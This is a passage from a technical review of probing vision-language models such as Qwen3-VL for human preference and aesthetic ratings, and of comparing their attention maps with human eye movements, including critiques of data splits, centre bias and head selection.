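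The score also depends on how broad each group is. Suppose 30% of users like cat pictures, 30% like dog pictures, and 20% like both. Each group alone scores 0.30, but a merged group scores 0.40 because it counts everyone who likes either. One group with a score of 0.64 combines seven of the original 200 groups. Large groups have a similar advantage, since a user needs only one favourite in a group to count. If the three parts contain equal numbers of images, the common groups hold about 12,000 images each and the niche groups about 2,000. Abdullahu and Grabner found that size and score correlate only to some extent. Pictures from the video game Second Life, for instance, are very numerous but have a low score. Even so, the CI score may partly measure how common a kind of picture is on Flickr.

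### Finding a direction for common interest

Immertreu and colleagues sampled 4,000 of these images from five bands of the CI score to cover its full range. They gave each image to Qwen3-VL-8B with the one-word prompt "Describe." and recorded the activity of every layer.

The probe on the last layer had an R² of 0.575 and a correlation of 0.776. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.112, while always guessing the mean score would have given an error of about 0.17.

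A linear probe amounts to choosing a direction in the space of vectors and measuring how far each picture lies along it. Immertreu and colleagues searched for such a direction in each layer with six methods:

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Role of the CI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | From the average vector of the lowest-scoring 20% of images to that of the highest-scoring 20% | Define the two sets |
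| First principal component | The direction in which the vectors vary most | None |
| Best principal component | The one of the first 1,000 such directions that correlates best with CI | Select the direction |
| Classification probe | The direction that best separates images above and below the median score | Fitted to them |
| Regression probe | The direction that best predicts the score itself | Fitted to them |
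| Sparse autoencoder | A weighted sum of 32 learned features, the 16 that rise most with CI and the 16 that fall most | Select and weight the features |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a vector from a small number of features. This one had 49,152 features and could use at most 16 per image.

On the test images, most of the six directions correlated with CI at more than 0.6 from quite early in the model, and all six correlated with it at 0.6 to 0.7 in the last few layers of the language model. Their readings also correlated with one another, at 0.37 to 0.92 in a middle layer of the encoder and 0.49 to 0.99 late in the language model. Immertreu and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that interest is a robust property of the model's internal geometry.

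Some of that agreement is inevitable because five of the methods use the same scores. If two readings each correlate at 0.7 with CI and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is also the lowest value in the late layer. But the higher values show that several methods found nearly the same direction.

The first principal component is more informative because it is computed without the scores. It correlated poorly with CI through much of the model and caught up only in the deepest layers, so the main way pictures differ there lines up with how widely people like them. That difference may still be one of subject matter, since the pictures furthest along the directions are typically natural landscapes and those at the other end tend to be mundane or cluttered scenes.

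### Readable information and weak grouping

A probe can show that information about interest is present, but not how much it contributes to the overall arrangement of the pictures. For that, Immertreu and colleagues used the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced to measure how well classes separate in a network's layers. The calculation first puts every dimension on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by twice its standard deviation. It then compares two average distances, where D is the number of dimensions:

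GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

A value of 0 means no separation, as with random class labels, and −1 means perfect separation. In tests on artificial data, Schilling and colleagues obtained −0.72 for two well-separated clouds of points and −0.14 for two that largely overlapped, where the best possible dividing line would put about 76% of the points on the correct side.

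To apply the measure, Immertreu and colleagues sorted the images into classes by CI score in three ways, which explains the ranges below.

| Layer | GDV |
|---|---|
| Image encoder, layer 5 | −0.011 to −0.030 |
| Image encoder, layer 13 | −0.037 to −0.062 |
| Image encoder, layer 26 (last) | −0.003 to −0.025 |
| Language model, layer 5 | −0.051 to −0.083 |
| Language model, layer 31 | −0.089 to −0.126 |
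| Language model, layer 35 | −0.097 to −0.135 |

Even the strongest value, −0.135, is close to the value Schilling and colleagues found for two largely overlapping clouds of points. The values in the table also appear to come from two-dimensional maps of the layers, and Immertreu and colleagues report that such maps generally showed stronger separation than the full vectors.

The weak separation in the encoder is compatible with the good linear readout there. For example, each picture's vector might contain 1,000 numbers, of which the first is +1 for widely liked pictures and −1 for niche ones, and the other 999 vary independently of it and of each other, each with a variance of 1. A linear probe can classify every picture correctly from the first number alone. The distance between two pictures, however, depends on all 1,000 numbers, so the first has almost no effect on which pictures lie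 close together. The average squared distance is 1,998 for two pictures of the same class and 2,002 for two of different classes, so the distances differ by only 0.1%, and the GDV is about −0.0007.

Immertreu and colleagues argue that interest is one of many features a probe can find in the encoder, and that the language model then reorganises the space so that interest becomes "a defining semantic category". The GDV does grow stronger through the language model, but high- and low-scoring pictures remain largely mixed, which is weak support for the word "defining". The change may also have little to do with interest. If the language model groups pictures by subject more than the encoder does, any score that depends on subject will separate better in the language model's later layers.

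The significance test doesn't rule this out. Immertreu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the images 1,000 times, and the real GDV was stronger than chance in every layer. But shuffling scores between individual images gives similar pictures unrelated scores, while in the real data every picture in a group has the same score. The real scores would therefore probably have passed this test even if each group had been given a random score.

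### Recognising the kind of picture

The same difficulty affects the main result. The 4,000 images have at most 119 different scores, one for each group. Immertreu and colleagues split the images at random within bands of the score, so images from the same group could appear in both the fitting and test sets. On average, the 2,800 fitting images included about 24 from each group, and the test set included another five. The probe could learn that sunsets score high and figurines score low, then do well on the test by recognising new sunsets and figurines.

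A linear probe could learn a separate score for each group of pictures. In the last layer, each picture is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the probe has far more weights than there are groups. If each group formed a tight cluster, the probe could give the 119 cluster centres almost any set of scores, whether they came from Flickr users or were random. Real groups are not that tight, so the probe can't do this perfectly, but an R² of 0.575 doesn't require a perfect fit.

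The result therefore has two readings. In the weaker one, Qwen3-VL distinguishes kinds of pictures, and the probe learns from the fitting images how widely people like each kind. In the stronger one, the model's vectors already share some feature across all the kinds that people like widely. Only the stronger reading supports the claim that the model has captured a regularity of human preference, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Immertreu and colleagues checked for identical images and found none, but similar images from the same group are enough to cause this ambiguity.

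They discuss a related concern. CLIP defined the groups, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started out as SigLIP-2, which is trained in a similar way, so the encoder may arrange pictures much as CLIP does. They reply that CLIP alone can't produce the scores, since these depend on what real users favourited. This is true of the 119 scores themselves, but CLIP's grouping determines which picture gets which score, and the probe has to predict that assignment. They also point out that directions in the language model do as well as those in the encoder, or better, although the language model did not start from anything like CLIP. However, the language model gets its information about the picture from the encoder, so its success is not independent evidence.

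Abdullahu and Grabner had already fitted a linear regression directly to the CLIP vectors and reported an R² of 0.66 on separate test images. Immertreu and colleagues do not mention this figure. It isn't strictly comparable with their 0.575 because the samples differ, but it is no evidence that the larger model adds anything to what a CLIP encoder contains.

### Why the predictions stop improving

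The correlation with CI levels off at about 0.7 to 0.8 early in the model. Immertreu and colleagues attribute this to how coarse the scores are. A poor snapshot and a professional photograph of the same mountain get the same score if they fall into the same group, so telling them apart doesn't raise a model's correlation.

Coarse scores can't explain the plateau by themselves. A picture's group determines its score exactly, so the scores lack the unpredictable noise found in ratings. A program that always recognised the group and looked up its score would reach R² = 1 without distinguishing good photographs from bad ones. To attribute the plateau to coarse scores, one would have to show that the probe can't avoid picking up the appeal of individual pictures.

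The regression on CLIP vectors suggests a different cause. The compression and clustering steps compute the score entirely from these vectors, yet a linear formula on them reached only 0.66, a correlation of about 0.81. A weighted sum evidently can't reproduce the borders between the groups, and this probably limits the probe on Qwen3-VL as well. That probe also had more weights than images to fit them on, and Qwen3-VL may divide pictures into kinds differently from CLIP.

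Immertreu and colleagues call for direct human judgements of individual images as the next step. These would be a better target, but they would be noisier and might well lower the correlation. Abdullahu and Grabner's regression already makes predictions for individual images, and some are plausible, such as ranking the Eiffel Tower at sunset above a selfie in front of it, and a burger in motion above a stationary one from the same group. These are selected examples, and nobody has compared them with human judgements.

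*Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) scores how memorable pictures are within a single category, so recognizing a teapot doesn't help a network predict the picture's score. A model built on features from an image-recognition network still reached a correlation of 0.64, close to the human consistency of 0.69. A within-category score for interest would show whether a VLM can tell a widely liked landscape from an ordinary one.

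### Holding out whole groups

Researchers could test the stronger reading with the existing data by keeping whole groups out of the fitting. They might fit the probe on 95 groups and test it on the other 24, then rotate until every group had been in the test set. To score sunsets highly when they were held out, the probe would have to rely on something they share with other widely liked kinds of pictures. Some of the 119 groups are closely related, such as different kinds of landscape, so it would be safer to hold out related groups together.

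This test would also show how little independent evidence the 4,000 images provide, since there are only 119 separate human measurements. A correlation of 0.6 across 119 groups has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.70, and the interval is wider if related groups count as partly the same observation.

Splitting data by group is already practical in VLM research. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes probes on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, for recognising hazards on construction sites. The 710 images form 355 pairs, and both images in a pair stay on the same side of the split so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a scene it was fitted on.

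Stricter separation of fitting and test images has cast doubt on some brain-decoding results. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that recreate the picture a person is looking at from a brain scan. Both translate the scan into CLIP vectors and other image features, then pass these to an image generator. They produced convincing pictures on a large data set whose fitting and test images came from the same few clusters. On a second data set, designed to keep the categories apart, the pictures still looked realistic but were often wrong, even for simple geometric shapes. An older, simpler method worked on both data sets. Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that the newer methods had mostly sorted scans into familiar categories, and the generator had supplied the rest of the picture.

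This doesn't show that the CI probe would fail. In simulations by the same team, predictions for new clusters improved when the fitting data included more clusters, and 119 groups of Flickr pictures may be varied enough. But we don't know what a probe on Qwen3-VL would predict for a kind of picture it hadn't been fitted on.

Immertreu and colleagues also leave out three comparisons that would help to interpret the R² of 0.575:

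- **An untrained network.** *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which probes VLMs for visual structure in their handling of text, refits every probe on a language model with random weights. The same check here would measure how much of the CI score a probe can recover without any training of the network.
- **A vision-only encoder.** Such encoders predict beauty ratings well, so one might also predict CI. Without this comparison, the result can't be credited to training on text or to the language model.
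- **A probe on shuffled scores.** *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) pairs each of its VLM probes with a control probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels. For CI it would be most useful to shuffle the scores between groups and keep each group intact. If a probe predicted these meaningless scores nearly as well as the real ones, recognising the kind of picture would explain most of the result.

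### Aesthetic attributes of single photographs

Ryu and Yanaka avoid the problem of shared scores because they use human data on individual pictures. They probed post-trained versions of Qwen3-VL, in three sizes, and Gemma 3, Google's VLM family, in two. For comparison, they also probed two sizes of DINOv3, the vision-only encoder. Each photograph in their main data set, AADB, has an overall aesthetic score and scores for eleven attributes, such as lighting, colour harmony and symmetry.

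They gave each photograph to a VLM with the prompt "Assess the aesthetics of this image." At every layer of the language model, they averaged the vectors at the prompt's word positions and, separately, at the image positions. They also averaged the vectors at each layer of the image encoder. They then used ridge regression to predict each attribute from each average. The table shows rank correlations on test photographs for the best VLM, read at the word positions, and for the better of the two DINOv3 encoders.

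| Attribute | Best VLM | Best DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.722 | 0.696 |
| Vivid colour | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| Content | 0.633 | 0.579 |
| Depth of field | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| Colour harmony | 0.523 | 0.482 |
| Light | 0.509 | 0.439 |
| Repetition | 0.461 | 0.451 |
| Balancing elements | 0.332 | 0.317 |
| Symmetry | 0.329 | 0.313 |
| Rule of thirds | 0.288 | 0.230 |
| Motion blur | 0.188 | 0.161 |
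| Overall score | 0.727 | 0.666 |

The low correlations are partly due to the data. More than half of the photographs have the same value for each of motion blur, repetition and symmetry, so there is little variation to predict. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to which attributes a model represents best.

For five of the eleven attributes, the better DINOv3 encoder beats at least one of the VLMs, although Ryu and Yanaka write that DINOv3 has the lowest correlations for nearly all attributes. Their table also compares the best of five VLMs with the best of two DINOv3 encoders. They chose each model's best layer using the test photographs, which favours models with many layers. The VLMs lead most clearly on light, rule of thirds, content and the overall score, by five to seven points each. Text may have helped there, but the VLMs differ from DINOv3 in so many other ways that this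 comparison can't isolate its effect.

Within the VLMs, the language model adds little to what the encoder already captures. The best correlation for the overall score rises from 0.707 in the encoder to 0.727 at the word positions, while for vivid colour it falls from 0.719 to 0.696. In Gemma 3, the content attribute becomes easier to read at the word positions during the early and middle layers, possibly because information moves there from the image positions. Qwen3-VL shows no such rise. Ryu and Yanaka suggest this may be because the model feeds the output of several encoder layers, not just the last, into the language model.

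Ryu and Yanaka tested whether the probes were detecting one general quality that makes a photograph score well on everything. They altered the photographs and repeated the probing with the smallest Qwen3-VL. Removing the colour greatly reduced the correlation for vivid colour but barely affected the one for the object attribute, and warping the shapes had the opposite effect. So at least these two attributes depend on different visual information.

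The wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The correlation for the overall score was 0.718 with a prompt to describe the day's weather in one sentence, compared with 0.725 with a prompt to assess the picture. A VLM's vectors contain this information whether or not the task requires it. As Ryu and Yanaka point out, the model doesn't necessarily use it when writing an answer.

### Predicting one person's ratings

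To study individual taste, Ryu and Yanaka used PARA, a collection of photographs, and LAPIS, a collection of artworks, both of which record who gave each rating. They sampled 200 people from each. For each person, they used one middle layer of the language model to fit a ridge regression to that person's ratings of 100 pictures, then tested it on their ratings of another 50.

They also fitted probes to each picture's average rating, to see how well general taste predicts an individual's ratings. The table gives rank correlations for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, averaged over people. The probe results were similar for the other models.

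| Prediction based on | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
|---|---|---|
| The score the model writes when asked | 0.570 | 0.176 |
| Probe on average ratings, 100 pictures | 0.603 | 0.420 |
| Probe on the person's own ratings, 100 pictures | 0.611 | 0.568 |
| Same, using only the eleven AADB attributes | 0.597 | 0.468 |
| Probe on the person's own ratings, 10 pictures | 0.401 | 0.390 |

For photographs, knowing a person's own ratings raises R² from 0.057 to 0.362, mainly because it shows how generously that person scores, but it hardly improves the ranking of the pictures. Most people in PARA largely agree with the average, so a probe for general taste ranks pictures nearly as well as a personal one. Ryu and Yanaka therefore repeated the test with the 50 people who agreed least with the average. For these people, the personal probe did modestly better than the general one with the smaller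 Gemma 3, reaching 0.463 compared with 0.422.

Individual taste matters much more for artworks. The personal probe scores 0.148 higher than the general one, well beyond the uncertainty from sampling a different set of 200 people. For one viewer, the general probe predicted higher ratings for finely detailed drawings, while the personal probe reflected the viewer's liking for colourful abstract work and little interest in realistic portraits. The eleven photographic attributes are enough to predict ratings of photographs, but using them alone loses a good deal of accuracy on artworks, so the vectors must contain further information that matters for paintings.

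That information may lie mostly in the image encoder. For artworks, a probe on the last encoder layer of the smallest Qwen3-VL reached 0.595, against 0.568 for the language-model layer. For photographs, the language-model layer scored higher, at 0.604 against 0.581. Ryu and Yanaka suspect that the language model learned about photographs from the many written critiques of them, and that the training data contains little comparable writing about art, but they did not test this. The personal predictions also have no vision-only comparison.

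The probes need a fair number of ratings. With only ten photographs, a personal probe does worse than one fitted to the average ratings of ten photographs (0.447), and much worse than prompting the model for a score. With 100, it comes close to the 0.620 reached by PIAA-ICI, a system designed to predict personal ratings and trained beforehand on thousands of other photographs from PARA. When Ryu and Yanaka transferred that system to artworks and gave it the same 100 ratings per person, it reached 0.206, compared with 0.568 for the probe. The VLM's vectors are evidently useful for a wider range of pictures than a specialised system's.

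It is hard to say how good 0.568 or 0.611 is in absolute terms, because people do not always give the same picture the same rating twice, and Ryu and Yanaka report no noise ceiling for individuals. The highest achievable score could be far above these values or quite close to them.

Ryu and Yanaka also ran an experiment that resembles the missing test for the CI score. They divided each person's LAPIS pictures into abstract and figurative works, fitted the personal probe on one kind and tested it on the other. Performance dropped substantially, to slightly above that of methods that rely on the model's written answers. They offer two explanations. The probes may depend heavily on which style a person prefers, which doesn't help to rank test pictures that all have the same style. Or people may want different things from abstract and figurative art, so no single formula would work for both.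 If the first explanation is right, a personal probe succeeds largely by recognising the kind of picture, as the CI probe may.

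## Attention weights compared with human eye movements

The probes described so far predict how people respond to a whole picture, and researchers have to fit them to human scores. Attention weights in principle allow a more direct comparison. A network already assigns a number to every patch of a picture, so researchers can map these numbers and compare the result with a fixation map without any fitting. But they must choose which numbers to use and how to score the match, and both choices affect the result considerably.

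### From weights to a map

Most current encoders and language models are transformers. In a transformer, each position has a query vector q, and each patch j has a key vector kⱼ. The weight that the position gives to patch j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Patches whose keys match the query get large weights. Each of a layer's parallel sets of weights comes from its own queries and keys, in a unit that researchers call an attention head, so every head produces its own map.

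Many image encoders have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole picture. Its attention weights over the patches make one map per head. A captioning model computes new weights for every word it writes, so researchers usually average them over the caption. A 14 by 14 grid of patches gives a map of 196 weights, which software enlarges to the size of the picture. These weights are different from the locations a model gives when asked to point. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compares those locations with human fixations.

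### Scoring the match

Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in the two maps. Other measures look only at the places where people's eyes rested. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map P to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the N fixated points:

NSS = (1/N) Σᵢ (P(xᵢ) − μ) / σ

A map unrelated to the fixations scores 0 on average. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the map gives a fixated point a higher value than a random point in the same picture, so chance is 0.5. Shuffled AUC instead takes the comparison points from fixations on other pictures.

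The last change matters because of centre bias. Suppose a picture is divided into nine equal squares and half of all fixations land in the middle square, whatever the picture shows. A map with a 1 in the middle square and 0 elsewhere contains no information about any picture, but it still gets an NSS of 1.24 and an AUC of 0.69 because fixated points are in the middle far more often than random ones. Its shuffled AUC is exactly 0.5 because the fixations on other pictures fall in the middle just as often.

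AUC therefore gives higher scores to maps that allow for centre bias, while shuffled AUC gives them lower scores, as *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) describes the same problem for NSS and for most measures that compare whole maps. Rank correlation also has this problem. However, photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, so if a viewer looks at a woman in the middle of a photograph, correcting for centre bias can remove the credit a model should get for locating her.

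### Early models and the saliency programs

In early comparisons, attention weights seemed to match human attention poorly. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub with the mouse to sharpen the regions needed to answer the question. The resulting maps record deliberate choices, not eye movements. Das and colleagues compared these maps with the models' attention maps and with the output of a saliency program, which had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people look when they have no particular task. The table gives rank correlations with the human maps.

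| Map | All pictures | Pictures where people avoided the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Best question-answering model | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency program | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Centre map | 0.458 | – |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

The saliency program scores well above the model, though it has no access to the question. Its maps correlated at 0.877 with a plain centre map, which scores nearly as well by itself. For the last column, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. This overcorrects, since any map that favours the middle will now tend to score below zero, but it does show that most of the program's lead came from favouring the centre. The model's score of 0.114 is positive but small.

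He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, tracked the eye movements of five people as they described 1,000 photographs aloud. The attention weights of a captioning model matched these fixations with an NSS of 1.128 and a shuffled AUC of 0.622. The shuffled AUC is well above the chance level of 0.5, so the weights contained some information about where people look in particular pictures. SalGAN, a saliency model trained on human fixations, scored higher, at 1.618 and 0.677, but its lead is weak evidence about what a network can learn without such data. Across pictures, the captioning model's match with gaze was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its captions (0.01).

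### Accuracy and training method

Later networks recognise objects far better, but *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) found that this did not make their maps of important pixels more like human ones. The network maps show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. The human maps come from ClickMe, a game in which players clicked on the parts of an object that would help a partner (in fact a neural network) to recognise it. The study did not measure attention weights or gaze.

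Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet. DenseNet121 matched the ClickMe players best, at 38% of the agreement between two halves of the players. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match declined as accuracy rose, and ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22%. Centre bias is also a problem here, because the average ClickMe map, used unchanged for every picture, did at least as well as half the networks.

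Fel and colleagues found the same decline in a test that didn't use pixel maps, which might simply be noisier for more accurate networks. They showed people and networks only some of an object's important parts and measured how accuracy grew as more became visible. The result seems solid for networks that classify ImageNet pictures, but it may not hold for attention weights or for networks trained on captions.

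The training method can affect how closely a model's attention matches human gaze, even when the architecture and images stay the same. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 vision transformers on ImageNet. Half learned to name the image categories, and half learned through DINO, a method that uses no labels or text. They then ran the networks on the frames of a 77-second video that 104 people had watched while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They treated the peak of each attention head's map as its gaze position and measured its distance from where people looked.

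The DINO networks came much closer to human gaze than the category-trained ones. With 12 layers, their five best heads were not significantly further from typical adult gaze than the adults themselves were (p = 0.10). Captions are therefore not required for a network to resemble human gaze or to predict beauty ratings.

Much of this resemblance comes from faces. About a sixth of the heads in the most human-like layers concentrated on faces, and the attention of these heads peaked on a face about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. All the clips in the video featured people. On a second set of videos, the match held for dramas with human actors but was weaker for cartoons and weaker still for nature films. Graph-based visual saliency (GBVS), a 2006 program that marks the parts of a picture that stand out, matched human gaze better in nature films than it had elsewhere. The face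 heads also picked out the odd item in artificial displays, such as a single shape of a different colour.

### Four captioning models and 49 viewers

In most of these studies the networks differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which part of a model makes its attention weights resemble gaze. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models to find out. They combined two encoders with two decoders, the part of the model that writes the caption:

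- The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up its description of a picture from small neighbourhoods, or a vision transformer (ViT), in which every patch can draw on every other from the first layer.
- The decoder was either a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that keeps a running summary of the words so far, or a transformer.

Both encoders had first learned to classify ImageNet images. All four models were then trained on the same set of about 414,000 image-caption pairs, with the same settings. For a second task, they were trained further on 3,299 captions about what a person in the image was paying attention to, such as "The man is paying attention to the red truck." None of the models received eye-tracking data, although the captions for the second task describe what people in the images were attending to.

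The human data came from eye-tracking recordings of 49 students looking at 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. In the Describe task, 22 students described the scene as a whole. In the Social task, the other 27 chose one person in the photograph and said where that person's attention was.

Christian and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a model's map and each viewer's fixation map, then averaged these correlations. They expressed the average as a percentage of the correlation between two viewers' maps, which was 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task.

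| | Match, Social | Match, Describe | Patches effectively used | Similarity of the maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT-LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN-Transformer | 74% | 60% | 91–118 | 0.344 |
| ViT-Transformer | 57% | 47% | 121–148 | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18–26 | 0.658 |

The LSTM decoders match gaze better than the transformer decoders with either encoder and in both tasks. The choice of decoder explains 43% of the variation in the viewers' average scores, while the choice of encoder explains 9%. Each LSTM also scores better than the transformer with the same encoder on NSS, AUC, shuffled AUC and two further measures. However, the LSTMs have one layer and the transformers have four, so the gap may not be due entirely to how each computes its weights. The experiment also has only one model for each combination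 of encoder and decoder.

The third column uses the entropy of each map to measure how widely its weight is spread, expressed as a number of patches. It ranges from 1, for a single sharp peak, to 196, for a perfectly even map. People's fixation maps correspond to about 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The LSTM maps correspond to about 195, so they are almost uniform, which makes the LSTM scores look stranger.

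A nearly uniform map can still get a high rank correlation, because only the order of the values matters. If all 196 weights were equal, each would be 0.0051. A patch with a weight of 0.0052 ranks above one with 0.0050, and this affects the correlation no less than the same ordering with a hundredfold difference. NSS doesn't fix this, because it rescales every map by its own standard deviation.

The LSTM models therefore rank the places in a picture much as viewers do, but give the top-ranked places hardly more weight than the rest. Averaged over the words of a caption, their maps are much less selective than the word "attention" suggests, though the weights for single words may be sharper because averaging flattens a map. Christian and colleagues point out that evenly spread maps may have an advantage here, because people look around a new picture to find out what is in it, and a map that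 covers everything allows for these exploratory fixations. Blurring the maps raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 points, but did not change the models' ranking.

The last column shows how much the maps change with the task. People's average maps for the two tasks correlate at 0.658. The LSTM maps change less, with correlations about 0.1 higher, and the transformer maps change more, with correlations about 0.31 lower. Christian and colleagues count the transformers' flexibility in their favour because people also shift their gaze with the task, but the LSTMs are closer to the human figure.

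### Removing the centre

Christian and colleagues also scored a map that is identical for every photograph: the average of all viewers' fixations on the other 199. In the Describe task this centre map reached 94% of the human reference, more than any of the four captioning models. To find out what the models' maps add to it, they used a partial correlation, which removes whatever two maps share with a third. For a model m, a viewer h and the centre map c, the standard formula is

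r(m,h | c) = [ r(m,h) − r(m,c)·r(h,c) ] / √[ (1 − r(m,c)²)(1 − r(h,c)²) ]

In the Describe task, the correlation between CNN-LSTM's attention maps and viewers' maps, r(m,h), is 0.222. The model's maps correlate with the centre map at 0.55, and the centre map correlates with viewers' maps at 0.233. The product of the last two correlations is 0.128, so over half of the model's apparent match with viewers could arise because both concentrate on the middle of the photograph. The partial correlation formula, which controls for the centre map, gives 0.116. Christian and colleagues calculated the partial correlation separately for each viewer and photograph, and report an average of 0.109.

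The human reference needs the same correction, because viewers agree partly by looking at the middle. The correction lowers it from 0.248 to 0.203, and 0.109 is 54% of the corrected value. The table below gives the percentages before and after the correction. They come from a separate analysis, in which two of the transformer scores are a point higher than in the table above.

| Map | Describe | Describe, centre removed | Social | Social, centre removed |
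|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT-LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN-Transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT-Transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Centre map | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| GBVS | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Spectral residual | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Edges | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
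| Mask of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Faces | 79% | 54% | 87% | 67% |

Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B are large, openly available VLMs, and Qwen3.5 is related to the Qwen3-VL models in the probing studies. Before the correction, Molmo and the much smaller CNN-LSTM appear to match human eye movements about equally well. Afterwards, Molmo keeps nearly all of its match in the Describe task, while CNN-LSTM drops to 54% and Qwen3.5 to 32%. Molmo's attention weights evidently contain a lot of information about where people look in a particular photograph, but Qwen3.5's contain much less, so this isn't a general property of large VLMs.

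The difference between Molmo and Qwen3.5 could come from the resolution of their attention maps. Molmo's map has 28 by 28 cells and Qwen3.5's has only 8 by 8, which is too coarse to mark a face in a crowd precisely. Both models also learned to connect words with locations in a picture, which is closer to training on gaze than learning from captions is.

The correction also changes the ranking of the four captioning models. Before it, the CNN encoder scored higher than the ViT encoder with both decoders, but with the centre removed, ViT-LSTM scores higher than CNN-LSTM in the Describe task. The LSTM decoders still score higher than the transformer decoders with the same encoder, though the gap for the CNN encoder in the Describe task is no longer statistically significant.

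Two simple image statistics beat all four captioning models in the Describe task once the centre is removed. One is spectral residual, a formula from 2007 that involves no training and marks the parts of a picture with unusual fine structure. The other is a map of the picture's edges. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Christian and colleagues blurred the spectral residual maps by the amount that gave the best score and left the models' maps unblurred. Still, judging by these scores, the captioning models' weights contain little that could not also come from such a formula. Molmo scores higher than both statistics, but its maps also correlate more strongly with the edge maps than any other model's do, with a rank correlation of 0.46. A second partial correlation, with edges removed as well as the centre, would show how much of Molmo's match with human eye movements depends on edges.

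The mask of people comes from annotations that mark every person in the photograph and nothing else. In the Social task it scores 98%, or 92% with the centre removed, well above every model. Viewers can be expected to look at people in this task, because it tells them to pick a person and work out where that person's attention is. A model whose weights favour people will therefore match the viewers' gaze even if it has no information about which person matters or what that person is looking at. Every photograph contained someone, so these scores may not carry over to pictures without people, where the DINO networks' match with gaze also weakened.

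### Why 100% is not the ceiling

Christian and colleagues call the agreement between two viewers the "upperbound", but a map can exceed it. One viewer's fixations on a photograph are a small sample and partly due to chance, so two viewers' fixations correlate poorly even if the viewers have the same tendencies. A map of the shared tendencies leaves out the chance fixations and will predict a new viewer's fixations better than another single viewer's can.

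The size of this effect can be estimated. If any two viewers' maps correlate at ρ, the average map of n viewers should correlate with a new viewer's map at

ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the Describe task, with ρ = 0.248 and 21 other viewers, the formula gives about 0.47, nearly twice the reference. This figure is rough because the formula treats the viewers as interchangeable and strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. Molmo's 0.234 is about 50% of 0.47, compared with 94% of the reference. With the centre removed, the average map should reach about 0.41, and Molmo's 0.180 is about 44% of that.

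None of this affects the order of the models, since they all share the same reference. But a score of 89% or 94% does not mean that a model has captured nearly everything viewers have in common. These percentages also can't be compared with those for beauty ratings, which are shares of variance and use the average of about a hundred people as their reference. For their five additional measures, Christian and colleagues used a better reference, the agreement between the average maps of two halves of the viewers.

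### Choosing the head

An LSTM decoder has a single set of attention weights for each word, but the transformers in this experiment have 32 heads, each with its own weights, and Molmo has 784. Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched human fixations, so human data helped choose the map. To keep this choice from inflating the score, they picked the head on 160 photographs and scored it on the other 40, then repeated this with different splits until every photograph had been in the test set. For the small transformers, the same head was chosen every time. Choosing and scoring on the same photographs would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003.

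Picking one of 784 maps is a mild form of fitting, with far less freedom than setting the thousands of weights in a linear probe. The LSTM models had no such choice and still scored higher than the small transformers, so head selection can't explain their lead. Because of this selection, the result for Molmo shows only that at least one of its heads has weights that resemble human gaze. The other heads may follow different patterns and matter just as much to the text Molmo writes, and even a close match would not show that model and viewer share a mechanism. An untrained copy of Molmo would be a useful control, since the best of 784 random maps might also match gaze to some degree.

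The earlier studies made similar choices. Yamamoto and colleagues took the five most human-like of 72 heads. They had just as many heads to choose from in their category-trained networks, so the advantage of DINO training stands, but the claim that the networks attend to videos as adults do holds only for selected heads. The study by He and colleagues used an even looser test. It counted a region that people had looked at as matched if any one of the encoder's 512 internal maps responded strongly there, and reported a match for about 78% of regions.

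### Predicting brain responses from the same maps
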